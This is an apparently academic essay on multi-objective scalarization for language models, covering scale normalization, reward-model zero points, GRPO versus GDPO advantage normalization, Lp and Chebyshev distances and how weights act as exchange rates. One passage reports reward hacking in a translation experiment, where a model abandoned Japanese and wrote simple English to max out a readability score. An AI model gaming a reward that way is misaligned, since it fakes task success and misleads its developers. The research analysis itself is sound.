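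| Formula | Divisors without D | Divisors with D | Nearest with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 33 and 32 | 33 and 72 | A |
| Z-score | 13.5 and 13.1 | 12.9 and 26.5 | A |
| Sum | 233 and 226 | 323 and 246 | B |
| Vector | 136.5 and 132.4 | 163.5 and 133.9 | B |

Without D, B is nearest to the ideal under all four formulas. With D, the z-score behaves like min-max and makes harmlessness count for less, because both formulas divide by how spread out the scores are. The sum and vector formulas have the opposite effect. D's 90 adds a lot to the helpfulness total and its 20 adds little to the harmlessness total, so helpfulness gets the larger divisor and harmlessness counts for more. B stays first, but C, which had been level with A, moves clearly ahead of it. (In TOPSIS, D also moves the anti-ideal.) The effect of adding an irrelevant model therefore depends on a formula that most users never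 think about.

### Fixed ends

Fixing the ends of each scale in advance prevents this directly. If harmlessness always runs from 0 to 100, D doesn't affect the other models' distances, and B wins at p = 2 whether or not D is on the list.

The endpoints of each scale then need their own justification. Suppose a developer argues, plausibly, that nobody would release a model with a harmlessness score below 50, and so sets the bottom of that scale at 50 while leaving helpfulness at 0 to 100. This halves the harmlessness divisor. Measured from (100, 100) at p = 2, the distances become 0.80 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.41 for C, so C wins. If the developer instead makes the same argument about helpfulness, which is also plausible, the distances are 0.41, 0.55 and 0.76, and A wins.

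The best justification for a scale's endpoints is that they mean the same thing on every scale. For example, the bottom of each scale could be the level at which the product becomes unusable, and the top the level beyond which users stop noticing improvements. Establishing this takes about as much judgement as setting weights. Still, fixed endpoints are open to inspection, and they don't change when a competitor is added, whereas a range taken from the data can.

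### Learned rewards have no natural zero

In training, the scores often come from a *reward model*, a model that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers and that then gives any answer a number. The usual statistical assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(y) is the reward of answer y, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

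The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 3 and 1 predict that people will prefer the first answer 88 percent of the time, and so do rewards of 103 and 101, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two pairs. Because people normally compare answers to the same prompt, the added constant, here 100, can even differ from one prompt to the next.

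The zero of a learned reward is therefore a convention, and no number on the scale marks a perfect answer or a harmless one. To measure distance from an ideal, a developer has to choose a value to serve as the ideal, such as the best reward seen in a sample.

This also rules out two of the four formulas, since the sum and vector formulas divide by a quantity that depends on where zero is. Subtracting 50 from all three original harmlessness scores keeps every gap between the models the same but lowers the total from 226 to 76. Under the sum formula at p = 2, this changes the model nearest the ideal from B to C. Min-max and z-scores are unaffected because they subtract a reference score first.

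In theory, the comparisons do fix the size of a unit, since a gap of 1 always means a 73 percent preference. But that unit measures how reliably people prefer one answer to another, so a trivial difference that everyone notices can produce a bigger gap than a serious one that people disagree about. Equal gaps in a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward therefore need not be equally important. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), describing a training method called GOPO, goes further and argues that only the rank order of such rewards is trustworthy. On this view, a gap of 0.6 might reflect a real difference in quality among some answers and nothing among others. This would be too pessimistic if the Bradley–Terry model fitted perfectly, but fitted reward models have errors, and those errors need not be the same size everywhere.

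### Summing first or scaling first

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models by reinforcement learning, avoids the missing zero by comparing answers only with each other. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and a scoring program or reward model grades them. Each answer then gets an *advantage*, which is its z-score within the group. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. With several rewards, developers usually add them up first. If answer j earns r_ij on objective i, its total and its advantage are

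$$R_j = \sum_i w_i\, r_{ij}, \qquad A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Subtracting the mean removes any constant that a reward model has added, but it leaves the units unchanged, so a reward with large numbers can dominate the others. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that, other things being equal, GRPO's advantages track the highest-variance rewards most closely. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, and under GRPO it rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model sometimes stopped writing Japanese altogether. It rewrote one sentence in simple English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99.

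Ichihara and colleagues addressed this by computing a separate z-score for each reward and adding the z-scores. Multiplying a reward by 10, or adding 10 to it, then doesn't change how the answers compare. Readability and accuracy rose only slightly, to 0.69 and 0.66, but a judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's 69 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for GRPO.

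Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, arrived at the same step in January 2026 by a different argument. *Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization* (GDPO) computes

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{r_{ij} - \bar r_i}{\sigma_i}$$

and then rescales the results over the whole training batch, so that they don't grow as developers add rewards. Liu and colleagues' objection to summing first is that different combinations of rewards can produce the same training signal. Take two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the other answer earns both, GRPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 again. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, before the batch rescaling.

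In that example, GRPO loses the information because it divides by the spread of the totals, but removing the division can make results worse. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-use task with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B. The reward for calling the right tools ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for following the required format was 0 or 1. Without the division, the model never learned the format and got it right in 0 percent of its answers, compared with 76.3 percent for GRPO and 80.7 percent for GDPO. Average accuracy over five runs was 30.2 percent for GRPO and 32.8 percent for GDPO.

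They also trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). On all five benchmarks, each model exceeded the length limit less often after GDPO than after GRPO. Accuracy was higher with GDPO in ten of the fifteen comparisons, lower in four and tied in one. The largest difference in GDPO's favor was on AIME, a set of American competition problems, where DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4 percent after GDPO and 23.1 percent after GRPO. The model had scored 29.8 percent before this training, so both methods reduced its accuracy as it learned to give shorter answers, but GDPO reduced it less.

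Models trained with either method learned the easy reward first, whatever its weight. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often a 7B model exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. This raised GDPO's AIME score from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, though length violations rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple on image captions, proves that GRPO also loses distinctions when rewards are continuous. In a group of three or more answers, with the other answers held fixed, GRPO gives an answer the same advantage for every mix of rewards that has the same total. This is not always a fault, because a weighted sum is meant to treat equal totals equally. A developer who means the weights literally should be content with that, while one who objects has rejected the weighted sum itself and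 needs to know what GDPO puts in its place.

### What dividing by the spread does

GDPO still uses a weighted sum, but with different weights. The coefficient on r_ij is w_i/σ_i, the same form that any divisor gives, except that σ_i now changes from prompt to prompt. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that, under standard simplifying assumptions, training with GDPO follows an objective that gives each reward weight w_i/σ_i on each prompt. A reward therefore has more influence on prompts where it varies little among the answers, but none where it does not vary at all.

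Suppose that a model writes four answers to one prompt, and that they score as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Total | GDPO advantage, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 170 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 81 | 151 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 82 | 132 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 83 | 113 | 0 |

GRPO strongly favours the first answer. GDPO rates all four equally, because one point of harmlessness now cancels twenty points of helpfulness. With slightly more weight on harmlessness, GDPO would train the model toward the fourth answer.

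Whether this is a mistake depends on why the harmlessness scores varied so little. The reward model may compress large differences in harm into a narrow range of scores, in which case GDPO has corrected a problem of scale. Or the four answers may be about equally harmless, in which case GDPO has magnified an unimportant difference. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only the standard deviation can't distinguish them.

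The problem is mild for rewards that are always 0 or 1. Olaleye and colleagues note that with four answers, the nonzero standard deviation of such a reward is either 0.50 or 0.58. With the sixteen answers per prompt that Liu and colleagues used for mathematics, the nonzero standard deviation can vary by a factor of about two.

Finely graded rewards are riskier. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendation lists, scored by how many of the people surveyed had named an item. If only one list in a group scores above zero, because one person out of 40 named an item on it, dividing by the tiny spread gives that list the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One training run with this averaged reward diverged. Another, which also controlled list length, did not, so this is a worst case, not the typical one.

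*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar distortion with a single combined reward. Groups scoring {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55} look alike after the division, although responses in the first group differ far more in quality. Training improved faster and reached higher rewards when the developers subtracted the mean and multiplied by a fixed number instead. This result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' 0 percent for format, because a fixed multiplier is safe when one reward already has a meaningful scale but does not help a small reward added to a large one.

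Another option is to discard the gaps between values and keep only their order. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to practise dementia care with a simulated patient, and replace each z-score with a rank, spaced evenly from −1 to 1. They do this because many answers tie on a reward, and one outlier then gives all the tied answers a negative score. Ranks don't really fix this. If seven answers tie and an eighth does better, the seven score −0.14 and the eighth scores 1, the same ratio as with z-scores. Ranks do keep any one reward from producing extreme values, but they treat small and large gaps alike. Song and colleagues keep serious safety violations out of the sum. A violation replaces whatever the answer earned elsewhere with a fixed penalty, so safety and progress don't need a common scale.

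### Later tests of GDPO

Other groups have since compared GDPO with summing first, using their own rewards. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, used seven rewards for writing code. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, tested tool use and mathematics, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, tested mathematics with a reward for short answers. Average accuracy, in percent, came out as follows:

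| Tested by | Task and model size | Summed first | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool use, 1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | Coding, 7B | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Tool use, 7B | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, 4B | 39.0 | 13.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics, 7B | 33.2 | 42.6 |

GDPO is usually a little better. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) also reports an average gain of 2 percent on questions about images. But on Hu and colleagues' three smaller models, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other.

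The model scored 25.8 percent before training and 13.4 percent after GDPO, which kept 98 percent of its answers within the length limit but left most of them wrong. Dividing by each reward's spread can't alone explain the failure, because Jiang and colleagues also ran a version that kept this division but left out GDPO's final rescaling over the batch, and it scored 38.8 percent. In Wang and colleagues' test, both methods ended below the untrained model's 47.8 percent because the length reward had cut answers from about 2,200 tokens to 834 under GRPO and 487 under GDPO.

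Two of these papers propose methods that, on inspection, go back to the developer's own weights. Jiang and colleagues' DVAO multiplies each weight by the reward's spread, so that the spread cancels:

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i\sigma_i}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}\cdot\frac{r_{ij}-\bar r_i}{\sigma_i} \;=\; \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(r_{ij}-\bar r_i)}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

The numerator of the right-hand fraction is R_j minus its mean, as in GRPO. For any one prompt, DVAO therefore ranks the answers in the same order as GRPO and changes only how strongly that prompt counts in training. Hu and colleagues' CorrGRPO also keeps GRPO's numerator, but divides it by a quantity based on the correlations between the rewards. In the papers that introduced them, DVAO scored 42.2 percent on the mathematics task and CorrGRPO 51.5 percent on the coding task, both ahead of the two older methods. So at least part of what looks like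 a better balance between values may come from better-sized training steps. The ranking isn't stable, however, since DVAO scored 40.0 percent in Wang and colleagues' test, behind GDPO.

Wang and colleagues return to scales with fixed endpoints. They keep GDPO's separate z-scores but multiply each weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the batch's average position on the reward's scale, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and γ sets the strength of the discount. A format reward that averages 0.95 out of 1 loses most of its weight, even if a few failures still make it vary. With γ = 0.75 the model scored 49.9 percent, the only trained version to beat the untrained one. The method depends on the stated top of the scale being reachable. If faulty tests cap a reward at 0.8, it will keep some of its weight even after the model can no longer improve on it.

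None of these divisors corrects for overlap between rewards. If a program gives the format reward only when the answer is correct, the two rewards tend to rise and fall together, and adding them counts their shared part twice. Olaleye and colleagues remove the overlap with *whitening*, which transforms the rewards so that they are uncorrelated before they are added. For tool use with three rewards, the resulting training reward was 3.8 percent higher than GDPO's, but accuracy on new problems was slightly lower. Whitening can also turn a positive weight into a negative one. With stated weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.98, the weights on the standardized rewards become 2.94 and −2.01. In one mathematics setting, where the developers gave format a positive weight smaller than the one on correctness, training lowered the format reward from 0.67 to 0.13.

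## The distance metric: total shortfall or worst shortfall

Once the shortfalls share a scale, the exponent p determines how far a good score on one objective can make up for a bad score on another. With both weights at 1 and the ideal fixed at (100, 100), each of the three invented models is nearest to the ideal under some exponent:

| p | A | B | C | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 50 | 46 | A |
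| 1.3 | 42.0 | 42.6 | 41.8 | C |
| 2 | 40.3 | 35.4 | 38.8 | B |
| infinity | 40 | 26 | 38 | B |

The winner changes from A to C at about p = 1.23 and from C to B at about p = 1.40. C's win is fragile because at p = 1.3 it leads A by only 0.2 points, less than the error in most test scores. B leads comfortably from p = 2 upwards.

### How p limits compensation

Suppose a chart shows each model as a point, with helpfulness along the bottom and harmlessness up the side. The points at a given distance from the ideal form a curve. At p = 1 the curve is a straight line sloping down at 45 degrees, and at p = 2 it is a quarter circle centred on the ideal. When p is infinite, it is two sides of a square whose corner points away from the ideal. As p rises, the curve through A bulges further from the ideal, and eventually B, in the middle of the chart, falls inside it.

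The slope of the curve is the rate of exchange between the objectives. If d₁ is a model's shortfall on helpfulness and d₂ its shortfall on harmlessness, then with equal weights one point of harmlessness is worth

$$\left(\frac{d_2}{d_1}\right)^{p-1}$$

points of helpfulness, for small changes. For the three models this gives:

| p | At A (5, 40) | At B (24, 26) | At C (38, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
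| 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.02 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.08 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 64 | 1.17 | 0.04 |

The exponent hardly matters for B, whose shortfalls are nearly equal, but it matters a great deal for A. Luque, Ruiz and colleagues describe the exponents as degrees of compensation in *On the Use of the Lp Distance in Reference Point-based Approaches*, ranging from full compensation at p = 1 to none at p = ∞.

Even when p is far below infinity, a high score on one value can only partly make up for a low score on another. If A's helpfulness rose to a perfect 100, its only shortfall would be 40 in harmlessness, so its distance would be 40 at every p. B's distance is below 40 once p exceeds about 1.48, so beyond that point no improvement in helpfulness can put A ahead of B while A's harmlessness stays at 60.

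Exponents below 1 bend the curves the other way and favor unbalanced options. Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric compromise programming*, study the limiting case p = 0, which they treat as the geometric mean of the shortfalls. By this measure, A is nearest to the ideal at 14.1, followed by C at 17.4 and B at 25.0. Salas-Molina and colleagues propose the method for "extreme seekers", such as product managers who want a product to stand out on some unusual feature. Using it to measure safety would be reckless, because a model with perfect helpfulness and zero harmlessness would count as ideal.

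### Why a weighted sum never picks B

B scores 76 on helpfulness and 74 on harmlessness. At the same helpfulness, the straight line from A to C has a harmlessness of 78.4, so B lies 4.4 points below the line. This rules B out, because a developer could send 42 percent of users to A and the other 58 percent to C, at random. The average scores would then be (76, 78.4), which match B on helpfulness and beat it on harmlessness.

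For any weights, this mixture's weighted sum is the average of A's and C's, so at least one of A and C scores as high as the mixture. The mixture, in turn, scores at least as high as B. If all the weight is on helpfulness, the mixture only ties with B, but A scores higher than both. Pareto-optimal options that no weighted sum can pick are called *unsupported*.

If random routing is acceptable and only average scores matter, the mixture is better than B, and it is closer to the ideal point under every distance with positive weights and a finite p. The developer therefore has a reason to choose B only if one model must serve everyone, as when a company publishes a single set of weights, or if it matters that each user gets a balanced model. A company that already routes requests between several models may not need one model to serve everyone.

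The choice of exponent can matter more as developers add objectives, because a weighted sum ignores balance and can then lose more by doing so. Büsing and colleagues proved that, with k objectives and the same weights, the weighted-sum winner is at most k^(1−1/p) times as far from the ideal as the nearest option, where p is the exponent used to measure distance. With two objectives, that limit is 1.41 times at p = 2 and 2 times at p = ∞. Option A, which wins the weighted sum at equal weights, is 1.14 times as far as B at p = 2 and 1.54 times as far at p = ∞. With ten objectives, the winner's largest weighted shortfall could be up to ten times that of the best option on this measure.

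### When the nearest option is Pareto-optimal

If p is finite and all weights are positive, the option nearest the reference point is Pareto-optimal. This also holds when some weights are zero, as long as no other option is equally near. Both results require a reference point that no option exceeds on any objective.

Plain distance penalizes an option for exceeding a single target, so it can favor a worse option even when no option meets every target in the reference point. In an example from Luque and colleagues, the reference point is (0.9, 0.8), and at p = 1 an option at (0.2, 0.81) is nearer to it than one at (0.3, 0.95), which is better on both objectives.

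To fix this, Luque and colleagues count only shortfalls when no option meets all the targets. When at least one does, they consider only the options that do and maximize the sum of the surpluses, each raised to the power 1/p. The exponent 1/p preserves the preference for balance, so at p = 2, surpluses of 10 and 10 score higher than surpluses of 19 and 1.

At p = infinity, positive weights guarantee only that the nearest option is *weakly Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other option beats it on every objective at once. For example, a copy of B with helpfulness of 74 instead of 76 would have shortfalls of (26, 26). Its Chebyshev distance would be 26, the same as B's, even though B is more helpful and just as harmless. If the nearest option is unique, it is fully Pareto-optimal, but a user can't always know in advance whether there will be a tie.

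The usual remedy is the *augmented Chebyshev distance*, which adds a small multiple ρ of the total:

$$D = \max_i\, w_i d_i + \rho \sum_i w_i d_i$$

With both weights at 1 and ρ = 0.01, B scores 26.50 and its inferior copy 26.52, so B wins. The ρ term is the same device as the ε term in Wierzbicki's achievement function, and ρ must be small for the same reason. If ρ is too small, however, a computer may round away the added sum.

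### Which options the weights can reach

Under the weighted Chebyshev distance, B wins when helpfulness has between about 41 and 62 percent of the weight. A wins above that range and C below it. Each Pareto-optimal option wins under some set of weights. In the proof, each weight is 1 divided by the option's shortfall on that objective. For B the weights are 1/24 and 1/26, which makes both of its weighted shortfalls exactly 1. Any other option must do worse than B on at least one objective, or B would not be Pareto-optimal, so its largest weighted shortfall is above 1. It is 1.54 for A and 1.58 for C.

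Finite exponents can do the same if they are large enough. For k objectives with whole-number scores between −M and M, Büsing and colleagues' theorem requires

$$p > \frac{\log k}{\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{2M}\right)}$$

Shifting scores from a 0 to 100 scale to a −50 to 50 scale gives a worst-case bound of about 70 for two objectives and about 231 for ten. For the three invented models, some choice of weights makes B the winner once p exceeds about 1.37.

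But p = 2 can't select every Pareto-optimal model. Suppose model F, at (68, 66), replaces B. F is Pareto-optimal, as are A and C, but it lies so far below the line between them that no weights make it the nearest at p = 2. Under the Chebyshev distance with equal weights, F is the nearest because its largest shortfall is 34, compared with 38 for C and 40 for A.

F seems a poor choice. Compared with A, it gives up 27 points of helpfulness to gain 6 of harmlessness, so its total shortfall is 66, while A's is 45. A developer may use the Chebyshev distance because it can reach every Pareto-optimal option, but some of those options are poor compromises that a weighted sum would not select.

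Very large exponents are also hard to compute with, since 40 raised to the power 231 is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Büsing and colleagues therefore also study the augmented form, which they call the "cornered" norm after the shape of its curves. For k objectives scored in whole numbers from 0 to 100, their result guarantees that any positive ρ below 1/(100k), or 0.005 for two objectives, is small enough that varying the weights can reach every Pareto-optimal option.

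### Total against worst

The usual account is that p balances the total shortfall against the largest one, and the three winners fit this account. As p increases from 1, the winner changes from A to C to B. The winner's total shortfall rises from 45 to 46 to 50, while its largest shortfall falls from 40 to 38 to 26.

Yu and Leitmann state the result for two objectives and a convex set of outcomes, which roughly means that mixtures of options are also available. As p rises, both the sum of the scores and the largest shortfall fall. For example, if A and C could be mixed in any proportion, the nearest mixture would be pure A at p = 1, 53 percent C at p = 2 and 54 percent C at infinity. Over that range, the total shortfall would rise only from 45 to 45.5, while the largest shortfall would fall from 40 to 22.8. When mixing is possible, balance therefore adds little to the total shortfall, and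 p = 2 is enough to get most of the reduction in the largest shortfall.

Convexity also ensures that each p strictly between 1 and infinity has a single nearest outcome, which moves smoothly as p changes. Under a further mild condition, the scores of these outcomes all lie between those of the nearest outcomes at p = 1 and p = infinity. This range of outcomes is called the *compromise set*. Salas-Molina and colleagues report a common assumption that the best decision is very unlikely to lie outside it.

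A short list of finished models doesn't have this property. The winner's helpfulness falls from 95 at p = 1 to 62 at p = 1.3, then rises to 76. An analyst who computed only the two extreme distances would see A and B win and might conclude that C never wins.

With more than two objectives, even the account of total against worst breaks down. *Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems* extends Yu's work and gives an example to show that the two-objective results are "almost impossible" to obtain for larger numbers. A simple case shows what can go wrong. Suppose that developers also score honesty, and that two models have these shortfalls:

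| Model | Shortfalls | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10, 10, 0) | 20 | 14.1 | 10 |
| Y | (11, 5, 5) | 21 | 13.1 | 11 |

X has both the smaller total shortfall and the smaller worst shortfall, but Y is nearer to the ideal point at every exponent p from about 1.2 to 7.2, including p = 2. This is because Y has one fairly large shortfall and X has two. That may be a sensible reason to prefer Y, but it isn't a compromise between the total and the worst shortfall, since X is better on both.

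A user who wants that compromise can minimize a weighted average of the two quantities, as in the extended form of goal programming. With λ as the weight on the total and 1 − λ on the worst shortfall, B wins until λ reaches about 0.74, A wins after that, and C never wins. C's total of 46 and worst shortfall of 38 put it just outside the line joining A and B on a chart of those two quantities, so C is unsupported there, as B is on the original chart. Two reasonable ways of moving from the total to the worst shortfall thus give different answers about whether C ever wins.

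### Risk aversion as a reason for a higher p

One proposal is to choose the exponent p according to the decision maker's attitude to risk. *Selecting the compromise programming metric* (1997), according to its abstract, obtains a "reliable specification" of the distance by linking it to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theory of risk. In *Compromise-Based Approach to Road Project Selection in Madrid Metropolitan Area*, Ballestero, Antón and Bielza (2003) propose that the exponent should be higher the more risk-averse the decision maker is. They apply this rule to five highway projects, scored on investment, rights of way, noise, travel cost savings and gains in urban land value. For road companies and other large investors, they recommend an exponent that tends to infinity.

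The rule wrongly treats imbalance as risk. Risk aversion is a dislike of uncertainty about an outcome, but the scores of A, B and C are known, so someone who chooses B over A is avoiding a lopsided model rather than a gamble.

The highway study accounts for uncertainty by scoring each road under several possible future conditions and averaging the results by probability. But the score falls linearly with distance from the ideal, so only the average distance matters. Suppose one model is certain to score (95, 60) and another has an even chance of scoring (95, 50) or (95, 70). At p = infinity, the first is 40 from the ideal, and the second is either 50 or 30 away, which also averages 40. The exponent that Ballestero and colleagues recommend for the most risk-averse people therefore gives the risky model the same average score as the certain one.

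Averaging the shortfalls raised to the power p, without taking the final root, would penalize the gamble, but the penalty would be larger when the score is high. At p = 2, an even chance of gaining or losing 5 points is as bad as a certain loss of 0.3 points when the score is 60, and 2.1 points when the score is 95. But most developers would worry more about an unpredictable drop in harmlessness when the model was already doing badly.

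In the later and more cautious *Portfolio Selection by Compromise Programming*, Ballestero, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues (2015) call the method deterministic and consider it inappropriate for choosing stock portfolios by expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. A cautious developer may still prefer a high p, perhaps because a serious weakness on one objective causes damage that strengths elsewhere can't undo. The developer should be able to support that claim about damage without appealing to an attitude toward risk.

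### Fairness between objectives and between people

González-Pachón and Romero (2016), in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, give the two extreme exponents an ethical meaning. They derive three principles from social choice theory as special cases of minimizing a distance with exponent p. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian principle of maximizing total happiness corresponds to p = 1, and John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged corresponds to p = infinity. The paper then combines the principles in an extended goal program, so that a group can measure how much of one principle it sacrifices for another.

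These labels make sense when each coordinate is a person, as in Yu's original theory of group decisions, where a large shortfall meant that someone had done badly. Salas-Molina and colleagues apply the labels to the criteria for an investment portfolio, and call p = infinity "Rawlsian" because it minimizes the largest shortfall on any criterion. But a criterion can't be treated unfairly, because the same investor gets both the portfolio's poor return and its low risk.

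Similarly, B is the most balanced of the three models between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it may still serve some users much worse than others. Its helpfulness score of 76 could be an average of 92 for half of its users and 60 for the other half, while C scores 62 for everyone. The worst-served users would then get slightly more helpful answers from C. A developer who wants fairness between people has to score the groups separately, because raising p on the overall averages doesn't account for differences between groups.

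Even with one coordinate per person, minimizing the Chebyshev distance can depart from Rawls by favoring someone other than the worst-off person. Suppose one person gets 60 out of a possible 100, and another gets 10 out of a possible 30. Their shortfalls from their own best outcomes are 40 and 20, so the rule gives priority to the first person, who is much better off. It protects the person with the lowest score only if everyone has the same ideal and the weights are equal. Choosing the reference point is therefore an ethical decision when people's values are being merged.

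For objectives, the choice between p = 1 and p = infinity depends on whether extra helpfulness can make up for missing harmlessness, which in turn depends on what the scores measure. If both scores represent money gained or saved, adding them is natural, and Luque and colleagues recommend p = 1 for cases such as budget overruns. They suggest p = 2 where straight-line distance has a physical meaning, as in choosing a location. But a harmlessness score below some level may represent harm that no amount of good advice can make up for. The developer then needs to set a minimum score, because even p = infinity would sacrifice harmlessness to reduce a larger weighted shortfall in helpfulness.

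### What an exponent in between means

In *The compromise criterion in MCDM*, Kami and Werczberger (1995) ranked fifteen lightweight construction systems for enclosing outdoor swimming pools on 26 criteria and examined how the ranking depended on p. They could explain the extremes, since p = 1 minimizes total regret and a very large p avoids very low performance. They wrote that intermediate values "lack a clear linguistic interpretation" and amount to a second compromise between the two strategies.

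Zak (2025), in *Choice of Norm for Evaluating Trade-off Solutions in Multi-criteria Optimisation Problems*, tried to compute the exponent p instead. The task was to steer a ship past four others, with criteria for safety, time and fuel. For each p from 1 to 6, Zak recorded the combined utility of the criteria and the largest individual loss, then chose p = 2 because it brought this pair closest to an ideal.

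This procedure still requires choosing an exponent, because the second distance needs one too, and Zak's figures use 2 again. The reported largest loss also rises from 0.98 at p = 1 to 15.3 at p = 6, although Zak writes that it should fall. With four equally weighted criteria, the largest loss at p = 6 cannot be more than 26 percent above the smallest one achievable, so these figures can't be largest losses. They don't support using p = 2 for ships or for any other problem. Zak more usefully concludes that the choice depends on what should take priority in the situation.

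The exchange rate gives every exponent a plain meaning, so Kami and Werczberger's complaint goes too far. With equal weights, if one shortfall is twice as large as another, reducing the larger by a point is worth 2^(p−1) times as much as reducing the smaller by a point. The ratio is 1 at p = 1, 2 at p = 2 and 4 at p = 3. Developers can therefore choose p by asking how much more a point is worth on an objective where the model is twice as far from the ideal.

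For the three invented models, a ratio below about 1.17 selects A, one between 1.17 and 1.32 selects C, and anything higher selects B. Few people could justify a ratio of 1.2 over 1.1, so the choice between A and C is close to arbitrary. But many could say with confidence that the ratio is at least 1.5, which would give them a reason to choose B that doesn't depend on the exact exponent.

A second question can test the first answer. If a point is worth twice as much when the shortfall doubles, the formula requires it to be worth four times as much when the shortfall quadruples. If a developer finds the first figure right and the second absurd, their preferences don't follow a power of the shortfall, and averaging the exponents implied by their two answers won't fix that. A penalty that rises at different rates over different ranges, like the one Charnes and Cooper used for the Coast Guard,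 would describe those preferences better.

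## Weights: what a stated priority commits you to

Suppose the developer of the three invented models decides that harmlessness matters twice as much as helpfulness, and doubles its weight. At p = 1, the new weight alone fixes how much helpfulness the developer will give up for a point of harmlessness. At any higher exponent, that rate also depends on how far the model already is from the ideal.

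### The exchange rate behind a weight

To find the rate, hold the distance constant and let one shortfall shrink while the other grows. In the general formula, cutting the helpfulness shortfall d₁ by a small amount δ₁ lowers the sum by about p·w₁·d₁^(p−1)·δ₁. Letting the harmlessness shortfall d₂ grow by δ₂ raises the sum by about p·w₂·d₂^(p−1)·δ₂. The two changes cancel when

$$\frac{\delta_2}{\delta_1} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}\left(\frac{d_1}{d_2}\right)^{p-1}$$

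This ratio is the number of points of harmlessness that one point of helpfulness is worth. At p = 1 the second factor is 1, so the weights alone set the rate. Measured from (100, 100), the rates are:

| Model | Shortfalls | p = 1, equal weights | p = 1, harmlessness doubled | p = 2, equal weights | p = 2, harmlessness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 40) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| B | (24, 26) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
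| C | (38, 8) | 1 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 2.38 |

At C, a developer who says harmlessness matters twice as much as helpfulness would still give up more than two points of harmlessness for one point of helpfulness. That may be sensible, since C is already close to the ideal on harmlessness, but "twice as important" describes that trade poorly. To make a point of harmlessness worth two points of helpfulness at p = 2, the developer would have to give harmlessness 9.5 times the weight of helpfulness at C, but only a quarter of its weight at A.

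Papers on language models often describe weights as measures of importance. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) defines a weight as "the relative importance of the k-th objective" and then uses it in a weighted sum. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes adapting a model to each user's specified weights. In a weighted sum, however, such weights are exchange rates between rewards, in whatever units the reward models use, and a user who enters 0.7 for harmlessness can't see what that rate is.

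Even in a weighted sum, only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying all the weights by 10 changes nothing. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026), in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, prove that for almost every set of positive weights, all the options that tie for best have the same score on every objective. With two objectives, the exceptions occur at no more than a countable number of weight ratios. For the three invented models, the only exception is when helpfulness gets about 49 percent of the weight, where A and C tie. The weights therefore nearly always determine the result, but a small change in them near that point can switch the choice from C to A, which lowers harmlessness by 32 points.

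### Inside or outside the power

Authors write the weight in two different places, often without comment. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization* (2013) puts it outside the power, as w_i d_i^p. *A Generalized Scalarization Method for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022), like Büsing and colleagues, puts it inside, as (w_i d_i)^p. With the weight inside, the exchange rate becomes

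$$\left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}\right)^{p}\left(\frac{d_1}{d_2}\right)^{p-1}$$

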